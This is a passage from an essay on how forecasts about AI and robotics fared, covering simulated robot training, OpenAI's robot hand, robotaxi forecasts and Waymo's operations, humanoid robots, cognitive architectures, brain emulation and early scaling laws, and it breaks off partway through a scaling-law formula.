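Domain randomisation prepares a network for the real world by training it in many different simulated ones. Suppose the simulator sets the friction between a finger and a cube at 0.5, but the real value is 0.6. A network trained only at 0.5 may drop the cube. If each practice run instead uses a random value between 0.3 and 0.9, the network has to learn movements that work across the whole range, which includes the real value. Engineers also vary the object's weight and size, the strength of the motors, the delay before they respond, and the colours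 and lighting in the camera image. A network with a memory can also adapt to the conditions it meets. If the cube slips more than expected in the first second, the network can tighten the grip in the next.

Simulation lets a robot practice many times, but the robot may still never find a reward. A technique called hindsight experience replay, or HER, lets it learn from failed attempts. Suppose a robot arm has to push a puck to a target and gets a reward only if the puck stops there. At first it nearly always misses. HER stores the failed attempt, then stores a second copy in which the target is the place where the puck stopped. The copy counts as a success, so it earns a reward. The network takes the goal g as an extra input and estimates Q(s, a, g), the value of action a in situation s when g is the goal. After many such attempts, the robot has learned to push the puck to many different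 places, eventually including the original target.

Hindsight Experience Replay (HER) trains a robot on its failed attempts as if the outcome it reached had been the goal. This works best when almost any outcome could have been a reasonable goal. It helps less with spinning a pen, because most failed attempts end with the robot dropping the pen, which teaches it little about spinning.

### OpenAI's robot hand

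Sutskever was enthusiastic about HER in a June 2017 progress report to Musk, one of the emails OpenAI later published. He promised that "in 6 months" a robot hand trained in simulation with HER would do at least one of three things: solve a Rubik's Cube, spin a pen, or rotate a pair of Chinese exercise balls in its palm. A month later he reported that the robot was getting closer to solving the cube, and wrote that robotics should be "completely solved" within three years. The video he attached showed a simulated cube with a person controlling the hand.

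The six months ended in December 2017 without a public result. In July 2018 OpenAI showed the hand turning a lettered block to positions the team specified. The network had trained for about a hundred simulated years. On the real hand it typically reached 13 positions in a row before it dropped the block or got stuck. A network trained without randomisation typically reached none, which is strong evidence that the success depended on randomisation.

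The hand solved a Rubik's Cube in October 2019, 28 months after the promise. OpenAI's *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* describes about 13,000 years of simulated practice, in which the software varied the simulation more widely whenever the network was doing well. The hand could keep working while wearing a rubber glove or with two fingers tied together. It succeeded in two of ten attempts at the hardest scrambles, which need 26 turns, and six of ten at easier ones needing 15 turns, so its success rates are known only roughly.

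The network had learned only how to move the cube. A standard algorithm calculated which turns would solve the puzzle, and in the best-performing version, sensors inside the cube measured how far each face had turned.

If all 26 turns were equally risky, a 20% success rate would mean the hand got each one right about 94% of the time, since 0.94^26 is about 0.2. To solve 99% of the hardest scrambles, it would have to get each turn right 99.96% of the time. A short video of a few turns would look nearly the same at either level of reliability.

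Sutskever's milestone arrived nearly two years late. The network learned in simulation, as expected, but it used Proximal Policy Optimization, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, instead of Hindsight Experience Replay (HER).

OpenAI closed its robotics team in 2020. Wojciech Zaremba, who had led it, explained in 2021 that the team had expected to get very far with reinforcement learning and data the system generated for itself. OpenAI had since made faster progress in fields where plenty of data already existed. It began hiring for robotics again in 2024, when it had language models to build on.

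### Forecasts for driverless cars

Car companies gave more dates than robotics researchers did:

| Forecaster | Made | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk, Tesla | October 2016 | A Tesla will drive itself from Los Angeles to New York by the end of 2017 | Tesla did not do it |
| Ford | August 2016 | Cars without steering wheels or pedals will carry paying passengers by 2021 | Ford's self-driving partner, Argo AI, closed in 2022 |
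| John Zimmer, Lyft | September 2016 | Self-driving cars will provide most Lyft rides by 2021 | People still drove nearly all of them |
| Rodney Brooks | January 2018 | No driverless taxi will pick people up anywhere they like, even in part of a major US city, before 2032 | Waymo opened to everyone in San Francisco in 2024, with limits on where it stops |

Brooks (2026), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, checked 20 predictions about self-driving cars that major executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none of those had come true, even late. His standard is strict, since he doesn't count a car as driverless if remote staff can help it, but forecasts such as Ford's would fail under a looser standard too.

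The same strictness helps Brooks's own forecast. He admits that Waymo, Google's sister company, now has a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like" the one he ruled out until 2032, but he doesn't count it as a miss because people at a control centre can tell the cars what to do. He has a point about what the industry promised, but a passenger driven across the city in an empty car would reasonably say that he was too pessimistic.

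### What robotaxis can do now

Waymo began carrying members of the public without a driver in the Phoenix area in 2020. It reached 14 cities in September 2026, when it added Denver, San Diego and Tampa (Compton, 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). Herger (2026, *4 Millionen Fahrten pro Monat?*) counted 13 metropolitan areas and cited Bloomberg's estimates of the fleet in each, which total more than 3,600 cars. Brooks cites an August 2025 estimate of about 1,800, so the fleet roughly doubled in a year. In October 2026 Waymo announced nearly 250 more square miles of coverage in five areas (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*).

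Waymo has moved from demonstrations to a working transport service. It completed 1,528,823 driverless rides in California alone in September 2026, or about 357,000 a week, according to the state regulator. Hubbard (2026), in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, describes this as a monthly record. Waymo's cars have driven more than 300 million miles without a driver, according to Fraga (2026), in *Waymo supera 300 milhões de milhas autônomas, mas prejuízo dispara*.

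Waymo's service still has limits. The company took its cars off freeways in May 2026 after several safety incidents, according to Brooks's *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*. When it opened to everyone in Dallas that August, it had not yet begun driverless tests on the city's freeways, according to Waymo's *From the road* (2026). Its cars drive nearly half of their California miles without a passenger. The Alphabet division that includes Waymo lost $2.05 billion on revenue of $372 million in the third quarter of 2026, according to Hong's *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion* (2026), though some of that loss came from the division's other businesses.

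The cars also rely on human workers. Brooks lists customer agents whom passengers can call, remote staff who tell a car which way to go when its software can't work it out, and gig workers who get around $20 for jobs such as closing a door left open. The remote staff give instructions but do not steer. Brooks reports that the cars are believed to need their help every few miles, but Waymo publishes no figure, and the frequency greatly affects whether the service can make money.

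A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed how relying on remote staff can cause problems for self-driving cars. Waymo's cars can treat a dark traffic light as a stop sign, and they got through more than 7,000 dark lights that day. But they sometimes asked staff to confirm the decision first, which human drivers don't need to do. So many cars asked at once that the staff fell behind, and waiting cars blocked junctions.

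It is also unclear which approach will spread furthest. Waymo fits its cars with many expensive sensors, while Tesla relies mainly on cameras. Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, told Patel that Tesla's approach was more scalable. Brooks says only Waymo and Amazon's Zoox matter in the United States. He pointed out in mid-2026 that Tesla's taxis still had an employee on board or in a car following them.

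Driverless taxis arrived, but later than most of the executives forecast and in far smaller numbers. In 2016 people mostly imagined a different product, a car they could buy that would take them anywhere, and nobody sells one.

### Robots in 2026

Robots have improved a lot since the 2015 contest, partly because engineers no longer write equations for each movement of a humanoid. They now train a network to control the whole body by reinforcement learning in a very large number of simulations, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why do humanoid robots still struggle with the small stuff* (2026). Atlas, the robot model that came second in 2015, moved haltingly. Its current version can breakdance and sort oddly shaped objects while a person uses a hockey stick to interfere.

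The other advance came from language models. A vision-language-action model takes a camera image and an instruction such as "put the cup in the sink", and produces movements:

1. Engineers start with a network that has already learned from text and images on the internet, so it can recognise a cup and a sink.
2. People operate robots by remote control to perform many tasks, and the engineers record what the cameras saw and how the joints moved.
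3. The network trains on these recordings to predict the next movement, much as a language model predicts the next word.
4. On the robot, it makes a prediction, the robot moves, the camera takes a new image, and the cycle repeats several times a second.

Google DeepMind's RT-2, from 2023, was trained on internet data as well as robot data. It represented each movement as a short string of numbers, so the same network could produce either words or actions. The internet training made it better at handling objects. In situations that the robot data did not cover, it succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for its predecessor, which lacked that training.

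Progress since then has surprised at least one sceptic, the roboticist Benjie Holson. In September 2025 he published 15 household challenges that he expected to take robots years, including opening a door with a key, and buttoning and hanging up a shirt. Within months the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them, according to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*.

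Robots that people can buy are much less capable on their own. 1X's humanoid NEO costs $20,000, but in October 2026 a person in a virtual-reality headset was still controlling it, according to Компьютерра's *Гуманоиды наконец-то пришли в квартиры, но с одним неловким нюансом* (2026). 1X plans for the robot to learn from its operators, much as Facebook hoped M would learn from its contractors. NEO's new hands can sense touch and control their force, but Vargas (2026), in *Home robots can already walk*, judged that it still needed reliable autonomy before it could handle everyday chores.

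Brooks wrote in mid-2026 that nobody had demonstrated a robot able to get around an ordinary cluttered home, even in a laboratory. Companies film their humanoids in "homes" with wide, clear walkways and no people in the way. Cleaning floors is still most of what home robots can reliably do without help, as it was in 2016, though they now do it better.

### The Beijing half-marathon

On 19 April 2026, a humanoid built by the Chinese phone maker Honor ran a half-marathon in Beijing in 50 minutes 26 seconds, faster than the human record of about 57 minutes. A year earlier, the winning robot had taken 2 hours 40 minutes 42 seconds, according to the Associated Press's *Humanoid robot runs faster than any person ever has* (2026). The winner's average speed rose from about 8 to 25 kilometres an hour.

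At Beijing's half-marathon for humanoid robots in 2025, only six robots from nearly 20 teams finished. More than 100 teams entered in 2026, and a larger share finished despite a course with more bends and slopes, according to Flanders-China's *Humanoid robot outruns humans at half-marathon in Beijing* (2026). About 40% of the robots navigated autonomously. Another Honor robot crossed the line first, in 48 minutes 19 seconds, but a person was controlling it, and the scoring rules favoured autonomous runners. One robot fell at the start and another hit a barrier.

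The race is good evidence about motors, cooling and balance, and about whether a humanoid can work hard for most of an hour without breaking. It provides very little evidence about how well robots can use their hands. A running robot touches only the ground and repeats the same movement thousands of times, and each step can correct a small error in the one before. Its engineers know the weight and length of every part, so they can simulate it accurately.

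Taking a glass out of a full dishwasher is harder because the robot doesn't know exactly how heavy or slippery the glass is, its own fingers hide the glass from the camera, and the other dishes may shift. Understanding AI's *Why humanoid robots won’t catch up* explains that the hard part is predicting how the outside world will respond to what the robot does, which makes dancing simpler than most other tasks. The robot may also be unable to undo a mistake such as breaking the glass, whereas a runner can recover from a stumble.

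### Why it took longer

A common explanation is that robots lack data. People had already written trillions of words, but nobody had recorded hand movements on that scale. Beijing's robot training centres collect hundreds of thousands of hours of data a year. Someone reading all of Llama 3's training text at 250 words a minute would need about 750 million hours, so the centres would take centuries to collect as many hours of data. An hour of reading is not equivalent to an hour of robot movement, but that difference is unlikely to account for such a large gap.

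Recent results support this explanation only in part. RT-2 and the quick progress on Holson's challenges suggest that robots need much less robot data when they start from a network trained on internet data. Waymo has hundreds of millions of miles of data but still keeps people on call. Brooks doubts that more data would be enough, because he thinks companies are collecting the wrong kind and trying to learn the wrong thing from it.

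The harm an error can do matters too. A chatbot can give a bad answer and try again, while a car that misjudges a cyclist can kill someone. This explains why chatbots reached the public before driverless cars did. It also helps to explain why warehouses are easier for robots than homes, since a company can train its staff and keep children out. A humanoid that has to balance poses an extra problem because it may fall on the person who presses its emergency stop, which usually cuts power to the motors.

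Karpathy's explanation is about reliability over long runs. Around 2014 he rode around Palo Alto in an early Waymo car, which drove perfectly, and he thought the technology was very close. He now describes the work that followed as a "march of nines", in which each further nine of reliability, such as going from 90% to 99% or from 99% to 99.9%, takes about the same effort. In his five years at Tesla, the team got through two or three nines.

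He could learn little from one perfect drive, because a car that makes a serious mistake once every 1,000 miles will complete a 10-mile demonstration without one 99% of the time. Over Waymo's 300 million miles, that car would make 300,000 serious mistakes. Patel said in the interview that a human driver makes a mistake about every 400,000 miles. At that rate, human drivers would make about 750 mistakes over the same distance.

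This explanation fits the results of 2025 and 2026 best. Robots have completed most of Holson's challenges, so many household tasks are no longer beyond them. But completing a task on camera doesn't show that a robot can do it reliably every day. A home robot that attempts 20 chores a day and succeeds at 95% of them will fail once a day on average, so the owner will have to watch it or pay someone else to. At 99.9% it will fail about once every seven weeks, which most people might accept. The remote operators of NEO and Waymo are there to make up for this shortfall in reliability.

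Brooks also blames hardware, which more training may not fix. He thinks robots need better hands and new mechanical designs, and predicts that the dexterity of deployed robots will remain "pathetic" compared with people's beyond 2036. Physical Intelligence's results count somewhat against him, because its robots used simple two-fingered grippers to do tasks that seemed to require good hands. The results don't cover his harder examples, such as steadying an old person getting out of bed. Pratt, who now runs Toyota's research institute, has become more cautious since 2015. He thinks that robots' "brains" are improving but that reasoning, a shortage of data and hype are still problems, according to the institute's *Humanoid Robots Hit a Turning Point as Their Brains Catch Up*.

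Hardware also spreads slowly, because a company has to build every car, while it can release a new language model to millions of users in a day. Brooks first saw a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and it took another 20 years for the idea to seem practical to most people.

### Was a body needed?

The claim that a machine needs a body to reason turned out to be wrong. Models without bodies, trained mainly on text, now prove theorems and write large programs. They probably do rely on the physical experience of the people whose writing they learned from. For example, a model can state that a full suitcase is heavy because somebody carried one and wrote about it. But the model gets the benefit of that experience without having any of its own, which the original claim held to be impossible.

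Robots also did not turn out to be the best place to develop general learning methods. OpenAI hoped that its work on robots would help the rest of its AI research. Its robot hand project produced good work on simulation, but most of the benefit has gone from language models to robots.

Brooks inferred from evolution that seeing and moving are harder than reasoning, and that a machine would have to master them before it could reason. The first claim looks very good in 2026, when AI can prove new theorems but a $20,000 robot needs an operator to tidy a kitchen. The second was wrong. Animals evolved movement before reasoning because they have to eat and escape before they can do anything else, and a computer doesn't have to do either.

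Brooks's remaining argument is that companies ignore weight and force when they train robots in physical skills. He distinguishes a situated machine, which responds to the world around it as things happen, from an embodied one, which also feels the physical effects of its own actions. He thinks companies train robots as though they were only situated, like "apps with legs and arms". He has a stake in this, since his current company sells wheeled warehouse robots, but the poor record of robots in physical contact with people supports his view.

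OpenAI's definition of AGI covers most paid work, so meeting it probably requires robots. The finished system would then need a body, but researchers did not need to start with one.

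## Cognitive architectures, neuroscience and brain emulation

Many researchers in the early 2010s thought general AI would need something like a human mind or brain, even if it could do without a body. People were, after all, the only evidence that general intelligence was possible.

### A survey of approaches in 2012–13

In 2012 and 2013 the philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom asked four groups of experts which research approaches might contribute most to high-level machine intelligence. They meant a machine that can do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person. The 170 respondents could tick as many of the 17 options as they liked. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, reported these results, among others:

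| Approach | Share of respondents |
|---|---|
| Cognitive science | 47.9% |
| Cognitive architectures | 42.0% |
| Algorithms found by studying the brain | 42.0% |
| Neural networks | 39.6% |
| Faster hardware | 37.3% |
| Large datasets | 35.5% |
| Embodied systems | 34.9% |
| Methods nobody knows yet | 32.5% |
| Whole brain emulation | 29.0% |
| Robotics | 4.1% |

The three most popular answers all involve studying how people think. Neural networks, large datasets and fast hardware, the combination that worked, come just below them as separate answers. The percentages don't show how many people chose all three of these.

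The exact ranking deserves little weight. Müller and Bostrom called their list an "eclectic mix" and included the question partly to get respondents thinking before they gave dates. The list did not include language modelling or reinforcement learning. Wording also clearly mattered, since "embodied systems" got more than eight times as many votes as "robotics", although a robot is the most obvious embodied system.

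Support for brain emulation varied widely between the groups surveyed. It got 46% among participants at two conferences on general AI and 0% among the field's most-cited authors. The conference group supplied about 33 of its roughly 49 votes.

### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a design for a whole mind. It specifies what kinds of memory the system has, how it represents knowledge, and how it decides what to do next. *A Review of 40 Years in Cognitive Architecture Research* (Kotseruba and Tsotsos, 2016) estimated that about 300 existed, at least a third of them still active. Only a few explicitly aimed at general AI. One was Soar, which John Laird, Allen Newell and Paul Rosenbloom began developing in the early 1980s.

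A standard exercise for Soar is a puzzle with a five-litre jug, a three-litre jug and a tap, in which the goal is to leave exactly one litre in the small jug. Soar works through it in a repeated cycle:

1. Its working memory holds the current situation, such as "both jugs are empty", and the goal.
2. Its long-term memory holds if-then rules. Every rule that fits the situation proposes an action, such as filling a jug, or gives a reason to prefer one action to another.
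3. Soar picks an action, carries it out and updates its working memory.
4. If the rules don't settle which action is best, Soar makes that choice a new, smaller problem. It might try out each action in imagination. Once it has an answer, it stores the result as a new rule, so it won't have to work it out again.

In the last step, called chunking, Soar learns from its own reasoning. But a programmer first has to decide that jugs, litres and pouring are the relevant concepts and write rules for them, and would have to do the same for other kinds of problems.

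Kotseruba and Tsotsos found more than 900 practical projects that used the 84 architectures they reviewed, so the research was useful. They were unimpressed by claims that deep learning could solve AI, and wrote that DeepMind's systems did not yet amount to "a unified model of intelligence". That was true at the time. But the designers of these architectures expected to achieve generality by combining separate components for memory, perception, planning and language. A single network trained on text covering many subjects got much further, as also happened with the Todai exam programs.

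### Copying a brain

Brain emulation would avoid the need to understand intelligence at all. If engineers could copy a brain accurately enough, the copy should think as the original did, even if nobody knew why. In Armstrong and Sotala's terms, it promised to replace insight with grind. Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, describe how it would work:

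1. Scan. Researchers record the activity of neurons in a living brain. After death they preserve the brain, cut it into slices tens of nanometres thick and photograph the slices with an electron microscope. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, and people correct its mistakes.
2. Model. Researchers give every neuron and connection an equation, and use the recordings to set the numbers in it.
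3. Simulate. A computer runs all the equations together, connected to a real or simulated body that supplies sensations and carries out movements.

One of the simplest equations treats a neuron as a leaky container for electric charge:

τ dV/dt = −(V − V₀) + R I

V is the neuron's voltage, V₀ its resting voltage and I the current arriving from other neurons. R determines how much a given current raises the voltage, and τ how quickly the voltage changes. When V reaches a threshold, the neuron fires and resets. Suppose it rests at −70 millivolts and fires at −50. A steady current with R I equal to 15 millivolts will never make it fire, but one with R I equal to 25 will make it fire repeatedly. A wiring diagram shows which neurons supply the current, but not the values of R, τ or the threshold.

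Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish an emulation, which reproduces the processes inside a brain, from a simulation, which reproduces only its outputs. A language model trained on someone's diary is a simulation. It would probably generate a false memory if asked about a childhood event that the diary leaves out, while an emulation would either have the memory or report that it didn't.

The Human Brain Project, Europe's best-funded attempt to model the brain, began in 2013 with a promise of €1 billion from the European Union and its partners. Its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it would be able to simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* describes what followed. In 2014 Markram and the two colleagues who led the project with him cut much of the research on cognition,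 and more than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest. The board replaced the three leaders' committee in 2015. The project received €607 million and ended in September 2023 without simulating a whole human brain.

The Human Brain Project did produce useful science, including detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and computer models of individual patients' brains, which doctors were testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery. One of its larger reconstructions covered about 5 million neurons in a region important for memory, compared with about 86 billion in a whole human brain. The European Commission's *Human Brain Project 10 years assessment* (2024), written by independent experts, credits the project with "a new paradigm of digital neuroscience". That praise is for the research as a whole, which can deserve it even though Markram's forecast was wrong.

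Many neuroscientists had called that forecast far-fetched from the beginning. Timothy O'Leary, a computational neuroscientist at Cambridge who was not involved in the project, doubted that it would have won its funding without a "ridiculously ambitious goal". Forecasts made to raise money are probably among the least reliable.

Brain mapping itself has advanced a lot. In September 2026 scientists published the first map of every connection in the brain and nerve cord of an adult male animal, a fruit fly, according to UKRI's *World-first map of a male fly brain a win for neuroscience*. Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system* reports that the map covers about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has about 500,000 times as many.

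The cost of mapping one neuron has fallen from an estimated $16,500 for the first complete map, of a tiny worm, to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish. At $100 per neuron, mapping a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion, and human neurons are bigger and harder to trace.

Missing data, as well as cost, holds back brain emulation. The worm C. elegans has only 302 neurons, and scientists have had its wiring diagram since the 1980s, yet models based on it reproduce only particular behaviours. Zanichelli and colleagues report that large computer clusters can already run simplified simulations approaching the size of a human brain. But researchers lack the data to make such a simulation behave like a real brain. Nobody has recorded every firing of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once, and nobody knows which chemical details a model can safely leave out.

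The most-cited authors, who gave brain emulation no votes, have been right so far. AI has helped brain mapping more than brain mapping has helped AI, because neural networks now do most of the tracing that people once did by hand.

### Objects, minds and causes

Cognitive scientists more modestly proposed copying what a young child knows. *Building Machines That Learn and Think Like People* (Lake, Ullman and colleagues, 2016) argued that deep learning lacked several ingredients of human thought. Its main example was Frostbite, an Atari game in which the player builds an igloo by jumping between moving ice floes. After the equivalent of 924 hours of play, DeepMind's network still scored less than 10% as well as a professional tester who had practised for about two hours. Later versions reached 96%, but also needed far more practice than a person. Two of the paper's authors watched two minutes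 of expert play on YouTube and matched the tester within 20 minutes.

People can also change goals. Someone who knows Frostbite can immediately try to get the lowest possible score, or to beat a friend by only a little to avoid embarrassing them. The network would have needed retraining for each new goal.

Lake and colleagues explained the difference by what people bring to the game:

- Infants as young as two months expect objects to continue existing and not to pass through one another.
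- Children understand that other people have goals. Someone who sees an expert avoid the birds in Frostbite can infer that birds are dangerous without touching one.
- People explain events by their causes, build new ideas out of familiar parts and use what they learned on one task to learn the next faster.

They had built a handwriting program along these lines. It treated a letter as a series of pen strokes, as a person writing it would, instead of as a pattern of dots. After practising on five alphabets, it could recognise a new character from one example about as well as people, who got 4% wrong. The best neural networks given the same practice got 23% wrong.

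Lake and colleagues said they were agnostic about whether the ingredients were innate or learned. Readers often take them to be arguing for building knowledge in by hand, which they saw as one option. Their agnosticism makes their main claim hard to test, because if a network trained only on data develops a good model of objects, they can say that it has acquired one of their ingredients.

Their claims about scale were riskier. They were not sure it was realistic to hope, as some researchers did, that much more data and computing power would be enough. They wrote that learning such representations from scratch in a fixed network "may be unfeasible regardless of how much training data are available". They also expected progress on language to follow from a better understanding of abilities that develop earlier, since infants know about objects and people before they can talk.

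Language came first instead. Pretraining on text enabled language models to accept a new goal in a sentence and learn a task from a few examples. Lake and colleagues had allowed that a new kind of network might be necessary, and the Transformer appeared the following year, but it had no built-in concepts of objects, minds or causes. Their doubts about scale were wrong for language, mathematics and programming.

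Physical common sense is a better test for their side. Psychologists test infants by showing them two nearly identical scenes, one of them impossible, such as a ball rolling behind a screen and vanishing, and measuring which surprises them more. In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos*, Garrido, Ballas and colleagues (2025) ran the same kind of test on a network trained to fill in hidden parts of ordinary videos. The network predicted an abstract summary of what came next instead of the exact picture, which is LeCun's newer way to avoid blurred predictions. They measured surprise as the distance between the network's prediction and what happened.

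The network picked out the impossible video 98% of the time on one set of tests, 66% on another and 62% on a third. Guessing would score 50% on each. Even a version trained on a week of video beat chance. Garrido and colleagues, including LeCun, concluded that this kind of knowledge doesn't have to be hardwired. But their network did not do significantly better than untrained ones on collisions or on whether solid objects can pass through each other.

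*Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (Su, LeGris and colleagues, 2025) reports a less encouraging result on a harder test, which used scenes with moving cameras and realistic shadows. Four video networks scored between 50% and 54%, while people score 96%. A network trained on more than 1.7 million hours of video got 52% and one trained on 128 hours got 54%, so more video evidently did not help. Video from cameras worn by young children did not help either. Su and colleagues suspect that a learner also needs to move and see the effects of its movements. That would be a problem for learning from video alone, but it is not evidence that the knowledge must be innate.

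Three of the 2016 paper's four authors returned to the question in *CogGym* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026). *CogGym* gave 50 models the questions that people had answered in 258 psychology experiments, and measured how well the models' average answers tracked people's. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the best models scored 0.59 on text, 0.58 on images and 0.43 on video. Two random halves of the human participants matched each other at 0.92 or better. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro was least like people on physical reasoning. Larger models did better, but progress was much slower than in mathematics or coding.

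This supports the view that language models don't think quite as people do, but it is weaker evidence that they think worse. Many of the experiments ask for opinions, such as how much blame someone deserves, so a model can disagree with people without making a mistake. In the 11 experiments with reported accuracy, people got 79% right and Gemini 73%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The models tested also date from April 2026 or earlier.

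The best defence of the 2016 argument is that it was about learning efficiently, and it has held up on that point. Language models still train on far more text than anyone could read. Lake and colleagues also said their paper had little bearing on AI that does not try to imitate people. Developers have mostly built that kind of AI and made up for its inefficiency with more data.

### Ideas borrowed from the brain

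A weaker claim is that neuroscience and psychology supplied useful ideas even though nobody copied a brain. Lake and colleagues gave attention, working memory and experience replay as examples. DeepMind's Atari networks depended on experience replay, which is the reuse of stored frames. It resembles the way a brain appears to replay recent experiences during rest, which some neuroscientists think helps to store memories.

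The artificial neuron clearly came from neuroscience, but neuroscience influenced some other techniques less than it seems. Human attention selects a little of what is in view and ignores the rest, and the early attention networks that Lake and colleagues described also took in an image as a series of glimpses. A Transformer takes in every word at once, so its attention has little in common with human attention except the name. DeepMind also had a purely practical reason to use replay, because consecutive frames are very similar.

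Backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each weight in a deep network, is evidence against modelling AI too closely on the brain. In 1989 Francis Crick pointed out that it seems to require signals to travel backwards along nerve fibres. Lake and colleagues thought it a very good thing that this objection had not stopped anyone from using backpropagation. Every leading AI system still depends on it.

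Neuroscience has also drawn on ideas from AI. Neuroscientists found that the firing of some dopamine-producing brain cells closely matches the gap between expected and actual reward, which Q-learning uses to correct its estimates.

### Do today's agents resemble Soar?

The cognitive architectures may have been right about the overall design of an agent. An AI agent of 2025 or 2026 usually consists of a language model inside a program that gives it memory and tools, and this arrangement looks familiar:

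| Function | Soar | Language-model agent |
|---|---|---|
| Current situation | Working memory | The text the model has in front of it |
| Lasting knowledge | If-then rules | The model's weights, plus saved notes and files |
| Choosing an action | Rules propose and rank actions | The model writes what to do next |
| Acting | Commands to a program or robot | Calls to tools such as a search engine |
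| Learning from its own work | Stores a new rule | Saves a note, if at all |

Some researchers have taken the resemblance seriously, including Theodore Sumers and three colleagues, who published *Cognitive Architectures for Language Agents* in 2023. But the resemblance doesn't show that the old research led to the new agents. Almost any system that works on a long task has to keep track of the situation, choose a step, take it and look at the result, so engineers could easily have arrived at the same loop on their own.

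The loop was also the easier part. Soar had one for decades without becoming generally capable, because people had to supply the knowledge it used to make choices. A language model supplies that knowledge, and even a simple loop around the model can complete many useful tasks.

When Soar solves a problem, it stores the solution in the same memory that it uses for every later decision, which agents still mostly can't do. An agent can save a note about what it learned, but it has to find and read the note next time. A system from the 1980s therefore avoided the limitation of fixed weights that Sutton complains about, though only for problems that someone had already described in rules.

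## How much computing power was expected to matter

Faster hardware was only one of many approaches that experts picked in the 2012–13 survey. Within five years, some laboratories had come to see computing power as their greatest need. OpenAI's emails show that Ilya Sutskever changed his mind about its importance in 16 months.

### Sutskever's change of mind

In a February 2016 email that OpenAI later published, Sutskever told Musk that nobody could build AI yet because researchers lacked key ideas. He said computers might also be too slow, but he couldn't tell. Large clusters of computers were well worth having, he wrote, but they "play a less important role" than ideas. The sums involved were still small. Under draft terms from that September, reproduced in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Microsoft would provide OpenAI with $60 million of computing for $10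 million.

On 12 June 2017 Sutskever wrote that 95% of progress came from the ability to run big experiments quickly. A laboratory can use a cluster to run many experiments at once or a single very large one. Running many at once had been the only practical option in the past, and he thought it much less useful, so a university group could compete with Google. But engineers had recently learned to combine hundreds of GPUs, the graphics chips that do most of the arithmetic in deep learning. They could now run an experiment 100 times as big as one machine could handle, in about the same time. Sutskever wanted ten times as many GPUs within two months.

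He did not explain where the 95% came from, and he was writing to a donor who could pay for the chips. Still, OpenAI's work on Dota 2 gave him a reason to change his mind, because even the simple one-against-one version used more than 1,000 processor cores per experiment.

In July 2017 he compared AI to physics. If a particle accelerator is too small, physicists can't discover how the universe works, however clever they are. He still thought several key ideas were missing, but expected researchers to find them once they had enough hardware to run the relevant experiments in 7 to 10 days, which he believed was how long past breakthroughs had taken to train. (OpenAI Five, which trained for ten months, soon broke that pattern.)

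The July email also predicted that deep learning hardware would speed up tenfold a year for the next four to five years, thanks to new chips designed for parallel work. It said OpenAI should go from 600 GPUs to 5,000 as soon as possible, for at most $12 million plus $5–6 million in running costs, and that AGI could ultimately be built "with less than $10B in hardware".

Musk came to expect much higher costs. In December 2018 he told OpenAI's leaders that several hundred million dollars would not be enough to keep up with Google, and that they needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

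### What researchers thought in 2016

AI Impacts' *2016 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2016) asked machine-learning researchers how much different inputs had mattered to AI progress. Respondents estimated how much less progress AI would have made over the past decade under different conditions, for example if computing hardware had become only 5 times cheaper instead of the actual 20 times. Each respondent answered three of the five questions, chosen at random.

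| Imagined change to the past decade | Median loss of progress | Respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware 5 times cheaper instead of 20 | 50% | 64 |
| Half as much progress in algorithms | 50% | 59 |
| Half as much effort on training data | 40% | 71 |
| Half as much funding | 40% | 68 |
| Half as much researcher effort | 30% | 71 |

These answers add up to 210%, so they aren't shares of the credit. If hardware had become 5 times cheaper instead of 20 times cheaper, computing power per dollar would have doubled about 46% fewer times. If only hardware mattered and every doubling counted equally, progress would also have been about 46% lower, which is close to the median answer. But the answer on algorithms is also what one would expect if only algorithms mattered.

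Both answers can be right if new algorithms and fast computers are of little use without each other. Or the respondents may have been guessing. The questions included example answers such as 20% and 75%, which could have influenced their answers.

The survey questions were about the past, so the answers can't be scored as forecasts. The questions were also about the price of hardware, while the biggest change in the next decade was in how much hardware companies bought.

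### Scaling laws

A scaling law is a formula for how a network's error falls as its developers use more data, more weights or more computing power. In December 2017, researchers at the Chinese company Baidu published evidence that such laws hold widely. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, trained networks on larger and larger portions of the same data, using about 50 years of GPU time in total. They did this for translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and in all four the error followed a power law:

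error = a × m^(−b)

Here m is the amount of training data, a is a constant for the task, and b determines how quickly the error falls as the data grows. Theorists had mostly predicted that b would be 0.5 or 1. If b is 0.5, quadrupling the data halves the error. For speech recognition b was about 0.3, so halving the error takes about ten times as much data. For language models that predict words b was only 0.066, so halving the loss would take nearly 40,000 times as much data.

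This made better language models look extremely expensive, but it also meant that anyone who could pay would probably get them. Hestness and colleagues wrote that progress in network design often depends on "unreliable epiphany", and that larger datasets and more computation were a less risky way to make progress. This kind of scaling was an example of what Armstrong and Sotala called grind.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, extended this to Transformers and to computing power:

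L = (C₀ / C)^0.05

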